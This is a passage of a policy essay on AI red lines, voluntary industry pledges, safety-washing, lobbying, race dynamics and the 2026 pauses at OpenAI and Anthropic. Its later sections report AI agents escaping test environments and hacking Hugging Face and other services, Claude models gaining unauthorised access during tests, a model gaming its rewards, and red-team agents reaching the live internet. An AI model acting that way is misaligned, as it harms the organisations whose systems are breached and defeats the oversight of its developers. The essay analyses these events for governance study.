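Advance notice helps because it separates the decision to change a line from the moment when crossing it becomes attractive, and it gives other parties time to object or protect themselves. A state leaving the Biological Weapons Convention must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of the extraordinary events that led to its decision. None of the three companies appears to have given the public comparable notice. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its framework, but it already suspected that it had a Critical model.

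Published reasons let outsiders check whether anything relevant has changed. New evidence that a danger is smaller, or that a test doesn't measure it, is a good reason to redraw a line. Pressure from competitors is a weaker reason, because the parties could have foreseen it when they made the promise, and resisting such pressure is much of what a red line is for. By this standard, OpenAI does fairly well, because it published a list of twelve changes with its 2025 revision and explained most of them. Anthropic also gave detailed reasons, some about the limits of its tests and some about competition. Google explained the least and did not directly address in its post why it had dropped the pledge on weapons.

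A party that has to give notice and reasons still judges its own compliance. An outside body that could examine the evidence and publish a finding would make it harder for a party to declare itself compliant, even if the body had no power to punish anyone. It would also give rivals something more reliable than the party's own word.

OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The arrangements cover access to a secure site, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. They came more than two months after the release of Astra. Under the 2025 framework, the company's leaders would still make the final decision, even if every assessor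 disagreed.

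## Endorsing voluntary red lines while resisting binding rules

The companies that write their own red lines and judge their own compliance also try to influence which lines become law. OpenAI, Google and Meta signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to publish plans for managing severe risks. That summer all three opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have made such plans compulsory for developers of the largest models. Critics suspect that companies make unenforceable promises to dissuade legislators from writing binding rules.

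### A test for safety-washing

The suspicion is older than the current red lines. Ben Wagner, in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), complained that technology companies were offering ethical principles as an easy alternative to law, a practice critics call ethics-washing. He thought such principles deserved more trust if outsiders helped write them, an independent body oversaw them, and the company explained how they related to its legal duties. Elettra Bietti, in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), agreed that companies misused the language of ethics but warned critics against treating all talk of ethics as public relations.

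Safety-washing is the same charge applied to promises about dangerous AI. A critic who wants to prove it has to show that

1. the company made a pledge specific enough for others to tell whether it kept it,
2. its conduct didn't match the pledge, and
3. it gained a better reputation or lighter regulation because of the pledge.

Critics often skip the third step, which is to show that the company benefited from the pledge itself. A company that breaks a promise that won it no credit has broken its word, but it hasn't engaged in ethics-washing. If it defeats a bill by warning about lost jobs, it gained from lobbying, not from its pledge.

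Opposing one bill therefore proves very little. The bill may be badly drafted, or it may demand things the company never promised. A company could also keep all its safety promises and still think Congress should write the rules instead of California. Supporting a bill can prove just as little, because the company may already follow its rules or expect it not to pass. A company reveals more when it opposes a law that would only require what it has already promised, or when it cites its promises as a reason to exempt it from the law.

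### What companies did after signing

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights, the files of numbers needed to run a model, from theft. These commitments covered procedures rather than red lines, but outsiders have checked them more thoroughly than any other company pledges. The companies presented the commitments as temporary, saying they intended to follow them until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

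Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreed about three quarters of the time and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple came last with 13. On protecting model weights the average was only 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 23 per cent, but the individual scores add up to 17.)

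A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did, and they have good reasons to keep some security arrangements secret. A few also had little to protect, either because they mostly didn't develop models or, in Meta's case, because they gave away the weights of their main model. Still, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so companies can evidently disclose something without helping thieves. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, so it misses two years of fairly rapid change.

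High scores can mislead too. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92 per cent, but half the companies made no models that produce either and got the points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, but companies also have a commercial reason to advertise this. The automated part of the search covered company actions since the start of 2023, about half a year before the first companies signed, so some companies may have scored points for things they were doing anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the next eight averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would again be a selection effect.

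These scores offer some evidence of whether conduct matched the pledges, but they leave a lot of room for doubt. They can't show whether a company gained anything by signing. Wang and colleagues make the related complaint that nobody set up a way to monitor the commitments or tell the public what came of them. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, explaining among other things what they did differently because of them.

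Later assessments of the Seoul commitments were no more favourable. Lily Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), found that 12 companies had published the safety frameworks they had promised, although 20 organisations had signed. The 12 frameworks scored between 8 and 35 per cent against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and most companies didn't say which capabilities would make them pause development. But the criteria are much more demanding than the Seoul text, so a company could score badly without breaking its promise.

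In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published detailed safety information only weeks later. Google said it was honouring its commitments. Such disputes are hard to settle because the commitments set no deadline for publishing this information and appointed nobody to decide who was right.

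### Lobbying over state and federal law

The companies that signed these pledges have taken different positions on binding rules. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, arguing that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate the dangers of advanced models. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after legislators made many of them, told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, said California should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

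A narrower transparency bill, SB 53, became law a year later with Anthropic's endorsement. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had proposed to the White House that companies in a voluntary partnership with the federal government get relief from state rules on the security of advanced models.

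OpenAI openly asked for lighter regulation in return for voluntary commitments, which comes close to meeting the third part of the test. But the request doesn't meet the second part, because OpenAI had an agreement that let a federal institute examine its models, and it was one of only two companies that Wang and colleagues credited with sharing information with the government. The request isn't safety-washing, though it may be bad policy because a voluntary agreement is easier to leave than a law.

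OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI models, when the governor signed it in December 2025. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants light federal regulation. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. When Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, a group that wants stricter rules and gets some of its money from Anthropic, spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the primary in June 2026.

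Over the whole election, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Neither sum is strong evidence of what the companies themselves want. Brockman gave his own money, but OpenAI's support for the RAISE Act looks rather weak when one of its leaders was helping to fund the campaign against the law's author. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million.

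It is also unclear how much the money achieved. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in late October that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) found that both groups had largely stopped supporting candidates directly in most general-election races. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress and 41 won, but many of those ran in safe seats. It also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Florida's next governor, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

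xAI went to court. It sued over Colorado's AI Act, as did the Justice Department, and in May 2026 Colorado replaced the act before any judge had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the privacy group as saying that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". xAI had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier. But the Colorado act was mostly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring, which the Seoul commitments don't cover, and nothing suggests that signing them helped xAI's case. This was open resistance to a binding rule, and a critic can object to it without accusing the company of hypocrisy.

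The argument over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is harder to interpret. Companies say they want one national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, made that case at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said that preemption was not an objective in itself, that state laws can conflict, and that the costs fall hardest on small firms. His group had already asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law on similar grounds, without success.

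Whether this is resistance depends on what would replace the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have left a gap in many areas where Congress had passed nothing. A House bill called the FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026 Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Companies that only want uniform rules could still reasonably object to the new version, since states could go further than the federal minimum. A company that rejected both a strict national standard and a federal minimum would be harder to defend.

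### OpenAI asks for mandatory rules

OpenAI's position shifted in September 2026. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote on 9 September that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". The company asked Congress for mandatory national rules before the end of the session, including incident reporting and independent assessments. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds that OpenAI wanted models to be required to pass evaluations before release. The company would keep supporting state laws until Congress acted.

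OpenAI also backed four California bills. It admitted that it had not endorsed some of them before and said a recent jump in AI capabilities had changed its mind, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Together with Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and support for Public First, this is the best evidence that AI developers don't always prefer promises to law.

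The California endorsements were a smaller concession by OpenAI than they might seem. Newsom signed two of the bills on the day OpenAI announced its support, so its backing came very late. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), one of the two, SB 813, sets criteria for recognising independent evaluators but doesn't itself oblige developers to hire any. The other, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, which covered audits will have to use from 2029. A third bill would regulate companies that make synthetic DNA. Only the fourth, which would require child-safety audits for companion chatbots, seems likely to put direct duties on an AI company soon.

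The request to Congress is more significant, because a compulsory evaluation before release could delay OpenAI's most valuable products. But OpenAI didn't name a particular federal bill, and a company can safely praise strict regulation in general while it waits to see the text. OpenAI also had reason to want a better reputation, since its agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

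The request can be sincere even though it serves OpenAI's interests. In the assurance game, a developer that would restrain itself if its rivals did too has good reason to want a law that binds them all. OpenAI's proposal would apply to a small group of leading developers, and the company said that compatible international standards would also be necessary. But a developer in a prisoner's dilemma might want the same law, since it does better when everyone shows restraint than when nobody does. Outsiders therefore can't infer from the request which game OpenAI thinks it is playing. The request is still evidence against the view that the company would prefer no enforceable rules at all. Better evidence will come when Congress has a final text and OpenAI has to decide whether to support it.

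### The White House accord

OpenAI signed another voluntary commitment twenty days after calling such commitments insufficient. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

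The accord has four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for models that get into systems they shouldn't. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the auditors' reports. OpenAI had said earlier that month that it saw voluntary standards as an addition to government oversight, not a replacement for it, so signing didn't contradict its request to Congress.

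The four layers concern how a company watches its models. None is a red line, because none names anything that a model or its developer must never do. The accord is almost the reverse of UNESCO's text on social scoring, which contains a prohibition but leaves states to report on themselves. The accord at least provides for outside checking, which the 2023 commitments lacked. But it doesn't say what auditors should test, and an auditor who finds a serious problem reports to the company's board. National Law Review mentions no duty to tell the public.

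For two months the accord had no deadlines. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December officials met the signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI, and the White House published the first dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

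| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance with the accord |

These dates make the pledge easier to check. In the new year, anyone can ask whether a company has an auditor and who it is, whereas outsiders had no comparable way to check most of the 2023 commitments. The commitment to a board review is weaker than the others because a company only has to aim to hold the meeting. Some of the promises may also change little. OpenAI had already announced in November that four outside organisations would assess its models, so it may have met much of the auditing requirement before it agreed to a date.

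As of early December 2026, nobody can tell whether the companies will follow the accord, so it is too early to call it safety-washing. But it is already plausible that the accord helps them avoid binding rules. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that, at the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

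The accord probably didn't cause the administration's reluctance to regulate, which began long before it. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The following February his staff wrote to a leader of Utah's senate that they were "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A Republican had written the bill, and it had passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports the bill then died in the state senate. The administration might well have left the companies alone even if they had refused to sign anything in September.

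### The Delhi declaration

Governments negotiating with one another also find voluntary texts easier to accept. At the end of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, 88 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. The United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier.

According to the Romanian magazine Capital's *88 de țări au semnat azi „Declarația de la Delhi”* (2026), disagreement over the wording delayed the closing by a day. Twelve states at first refused to sign but agreed after the drafters added a clause making the guidelines voluntary, which also let the United States maintain its position. If this account is right, it is an unusually clear case of governments agreeing to a text because it didn't bind them.

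Capital's report relies on a single news agency, EFE, and doesn't name the 12 states or explain what each objected to. Summit declarations of this kind rarely create legal duties, so the clause may have stated what most delegations already assumed. Other changes to the wording could also have mattered.

American policy makes the story believable, however. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a speech in Delhi in which Michael Kratsios, head of the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI. A government with that view could hardly have signed a binding text. Safety-washing is also the wrong charge, because the government was quite open about its reasons and nobody who listened to Kratsios would have thought the United States had accepted international limits.

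The Delhi summit also produced no red lines, though the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had hoped it would endorse some. The measures Capital describes are a shared collection of safety advice called the Trusted AI Commons, a plan to give poor countries access to chips at fair prices, and help for workers whose jobs AI replaces. The voluntary clause apparently led more countries to sign, but the text forbids very little.

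### Whether pledges displace regulation

Critics who worry that voluntary pledges provide cover for resisting binding rules need evidence that a pledge reduces support for a law. The best experiments come from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told American voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes in which companies limited their own behaviour. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter government rules. The effect on activists and officials is striking because they ought to be harder to reassure than ordinary voters.

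The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. An earlier version of the study, a working paper by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. For AI, this means that a pledge by one company would do little to prevent regulation, while a pledge by all the leading developers could be quite effective. The six signatories of the White House accord include most of the best-known American developers, so the accord comes closer to industry-wide participation than any single company's safety policy does.

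Malhotra suggested in a 2019 article for the Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies may do this deliberately, going beyond what the law requires to convince the public and politicians that they are dealing with the problem, so that costly rules look unnecessary. Egorov and Harstad reach a similar result in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, using a mathematical model of a company, activists and a possible regulator. When a regulator might step in, the company regulates itself to keep the regulator out, and activists keep up their boycotts to bring the regulator in. Without a regulator, the company regulates itself only because activists push it to.

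International AI red lines partly resemble both of these cases. No world regulator exists, so companies should have little motive to make promises to pre-empt one. But national legislators can pass binding laws, and they can treat an international pledge as a reason to wait. A global declaration is therefore most likely to help companies avoid binding rules in the countries closest to regulating, such as the United States at present.

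American politics since the accord hasn't followed the pattern in the experiments. In NBC's exit poll in November, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against the technology industry, won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act as stricter than the original, with more incident reporting and new audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. A year of AI-enabled hacking and anger about data centres outweighed any reassurance the accord gave.

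That doesn't show the accord had no effect, because nobody knows what legislators would have done without it. The people in the experiments were also thinking about environmental problems, and few can have had such alarming news in mind. A pledge might reassure people in a quiet year but not after a series of accidents.

A small effect could still matter, because American legislation is easy to block. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and the president can veto whatever passes. The accord can displace a law without persuading the public if it gives a few undecided senators a respectable reason to wait for the auditors' first reports. Displacement would be clear if a senator cited the accord when voting against a bill, or a sponsor dropped one because of it. Trahan has so far pressed on with hers, and may go ahead with her stricter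 version without her Republican co-author.

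## Whether developers' own interest makes red lines redundant

A company may lobby against a law without wanting to do what the law forbids. Losing control of a model is bad for business, and a developer whose product helped somebody start an epidemic would probably not survive the scandal. An unenforced red line seems to add nothing, because developers who already want to avoid the harm will do so without signing anything, and a promise without inspectors or penalties won't stop the others.

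Nearly every developer wants to avoid causing a disaster, but that does not necessarily make red lines redundant. Each developer still accepts some risk, and how much it accepts may depend on what its rivals are doing.

### How much risk a company will accept

Suppose that crossing a red line would earn a company 10, and that a disaster would cost the company 100 and the world 100,000. If p is the probability of a disaster, the company's expected loss from crossing is 100p, so it holds back only if p exceeds 10 per cent. The world's expected loss is 100,000p. If nobody except the company gains anything, restraint would be better for the world once p exceeded 0.01 per cent.

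At a risk of 1 per cent, the company goes ahead because it gains 10 and its expected loss is only 1, while the expected loss to the world is 1,000. The company's managers may sincerely fear a disaster, but not enough to give up the profit. The gap would be smaller if crossing the line also helped the public, for example by speeding up medical research. If the total benefit were 1,000 instead of 10, crossing the line would be worthwhile for the world at a risk of up to 1 per cent, which is still only a tenth of the risk the company would accept.

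Limited liability is one reason the company's loss is so much smaller than the world's. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and a court can't collect more than the company owns. If the company in the example were worth only 20, it would hold back only when the risk exceeded 50 per cent. If it were worth less than 10, it would expect to profit from crossing at any level of risk. A struggling start-up therefore has less reason to be careful than a rich company. In the worst disasters executives could also lose their lives, but that is a small part of the total loss.

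### Racing to finish first

Competition can make developers reckless even when a disaster would ruin them all. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model's rules. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

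In the original model, s is also the probability that the winner avoids disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe win.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − d, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If the follower lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). It will leave the leader alone only if

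s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which means s ≤ d/e

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the maximum is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is at least 50 per cent. With a lead of 0.05 and the same enmity, it is at least 87.5 per cent. These figures aren't forecasts, but the teams in the model run these risks even though none of them wants a disaster.

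Now suppose both teams promise full safety. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, keeping the promise would raise the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 1 and the follower's from 0.3 to 0.6. But the follower could get almost 0.8 by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.8 and winning, so an unenforced promise would fail. If enmity were only 0.1, the follower would get 0.9 by letting the leader win safely and would have no reason to cheat. The leader might still cut corners for fear that the follower would, and a believable promise could remove that fear.

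Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and more enmity between them can make a disaster more likely, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* also reports, as a surprising result, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another. This complicates the case for inspections, which should calm a race if they show that a rival is keeping its promise but could speed it up if they reveal that the rival is only slightly behind.

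Researchers also disagree about whether racing makes sense at all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of coming second is so strong that players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is worthwhile whatever the other side does, arguing that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race and may overestimate what it would win. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. Even if it did, each government would still need to know that its rivals also saw a moratorium as in their interest.

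### What a shared line could add

This is an assurance game, in which each side would show restraint if it were confident enough that the other would, but self-interest alone doesn't give either side that confidence.

Developers may also disagree about when to stop. If three developers would each stop when they put the next model's risk of disaster above 10 per cent, but they estimate that risk at 4, 9 and 15 per cent, only the third stops. It falls behind without making anybody much safer. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one badly underestimates the danger, and that developer can cause the disaster on its own.

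If the three developers had agreed beforehand to stop when a model passed a particular test, they would not have to agree on the probability of a disaster. Each could also tell whether the others had stopped at the agreed point, if they all published their results honestly. The agreement would not restrain a developer determined to win, but it could restrain one that wanted to stop and didn't know whether its rivals meant the same thing by stopping.

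### Where private and public interests part

How much a red line could add also depends on who profits from crossing it.

| Proposed line | Who gains by crossing it | Who suffers | How far the developer's own interest protects the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The developer, by moving faster | Potentially everyone, including the developer | Far for visible accidents, less far for rare catastrophes |
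| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Few paying customers | The public, and the developer through lawsuits and scandal | Fairly far, though safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users |
| Mass surveillance | Governments and their suppliers | The people under surveillance | Not far |
| Autonomous weapons | Armed forces and their suppliers | Soldiers and civilians, often abroad | Not far |
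| Mass persuasion | Political campaigns, governments and advertisers | Voters and consumers | Not far, because the harm is hard to trace |

Developers have the strongest reasons of their own to prevent loss of control and weapons uplift (help that makes weapons easier to build). Even for these risks, the earlier calculation suggests they will accept more risk than the public would. With surveillance and autonomous weapons, the customer is often the government that would have to enforce the red line, and the victims may have no contract with the developer and no court that will hear their case.

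The line on persuasion in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* covers systems that demonstrably out-persuade human experts and that someone uses to manipulate large populations at once. Voters may never learn that they were manipulated. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, when it was tracking only dangers whose harm would be severe and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Manipulation that slowly damages elections fits those criteria poorly. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a problem for society and regulators. If so, restraint would have to come from outside the developer's own safety policy.

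### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own models. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work.

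| What stopped | Reason | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on new models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack | After two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run | New safety and security requirements after the attack | 28 August |
| OpenAI's work on Astra that missed new controls | Possible Critical hacking ability | In stages |
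| Anthropic's outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | The Claude incidents | Mostly by 31 August |
| OpenAI's training of its most capable models | An agent's access to the internet in September | 1 October, after 11 days |

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

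The pauses in training were short and partial. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described the two companies' position on 1 September as "neither is stopping". OpenAI's September incident came about three weeks after it restarted its largest training run. During the pause that followed, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, which led to repairs. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company barred internet access when it resumed training.

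### Did a declared line cause the restraint?

Most of these pauses followed an incident, and no published threshold seems to have triggered them. In February, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training when safeguards fell short, but it still paused some training in the summer, citing the incidents.

Anthropic had also shown restraint before the incidents came to light. In February it threw away three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments as faulty during that time. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and temporarily stopped developing most new product features. No red line required these steps, and self-interest was probably enough to motivate them, because a model that cheats is a worse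 product and weak security exposes the company to theft.

But Anthropic admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by other organisations, and its models broke into outsiders' systems during those evaluations. The gap may have been an oversight, but a company's own interest is also probably weakest there. A developer can also fail to prevent harm that it sincerely wants to avoid. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

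Astra is the best candidate for a case in which a declared red line worked. It was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI paused some of the work on it within a day of finding that it might be Critical. OpenAI says the same finding led it to monitor all use of Astra with tools. It had previously required such monitoring only for training and evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the company's framework.

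The incident can't be ruled out as a cause even here. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but also said the attack had underscored their urgency. Weeks after such an embarrassment, OpenAI might have delayed a powerful hacking model even if it had no framework. The threshold probably still affected what it did to Astra and how quickly. A developer that stopped at its own line in a year without accidents would be better evidence.

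### Calls for a coordinated pace

Staff at both companies wanted more than separate pauses. After the Hugging Face attack, safety experts, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. Anthropic itself said that everyone would gain if developers soon agreed on a "lawful", effective and verifiable way to coordinate their pace. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that developers should start building tools to coordinate pacing across companies and countries. He had also signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, as had Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed as an organisation.

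In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei about pacing and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators.

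These statements suggest, but don't prove, that some leading developers would prefer mutual restraint to a race. A company that meant to cheat would also want its rivals to slow down. The demand for verification is stronger evidence, because a cheat would have to let inspectors in too. Altman's reply also shows that one company's promise can lead a rival to match it, although letting evaluators in is a much smaller concession than stopping a training run.

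Competition law is another obstacle, as Anthropic's word "lawful" suggests, because a pact to slow down could look like a deal between rivals that the law discourages. During the summer each company paused and restarted on its own schedule, and neither appears to have made its pause conditional on the other's.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons tested what a developer would do when its customer wanted it to cross a line. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and that September it insisted on being free to put the model to "all lawful uses". In a later court filing, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous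 warfare.

After Anthropic refused to give up those two, President Trump ordered all federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using its products, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, which stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million and an unknown amount of business with those contractors.

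Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal. OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of the ban. Altman said the contract reflected the same two principles, but it allowed use for all lawful purposes, the standard Anthropic had rejected. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording against domestic surveillance.

The episode counts against the claim that an unenforced promise never holds when keeping it is against the developer's interest. Anthropic kept the two limits even though the government punished it for doing so and no outside body would have punished it for giving way. On Anthropic's account, its other restrictions did not survive. A critic can reply that the company's leaders cared about these uses and would have refused them without written limits. But defending the limits in public would have made it harder for Anthropic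 to retreat in front of its employees and customers. This one case is not enough to separate the two explanations.

Anthropic's refusal was also a costly signal, and much better evidence of its intentions than a signature on a declaration. It did less to prevent the uses Anthropic objected to, because the Pentagon could buy AI elsewhere. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to punish the whole industry.

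The courts have so far ruled partly for Anthropic and partly for the government. In March Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In August she ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But the Pentagon had also acted under a second law. Anthropic challenged that action in Washington and lost by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors using it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

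The majority in Washington had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law concerns what a company does, not why. If that reading stands, an openly declared limit built into a model can count against the developer, however sincere it is. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse wrote that the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until it does, any developer that wants to impose similar limits on the Pentagon risks the same penalty.

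## How law without sanctions can guide conduct

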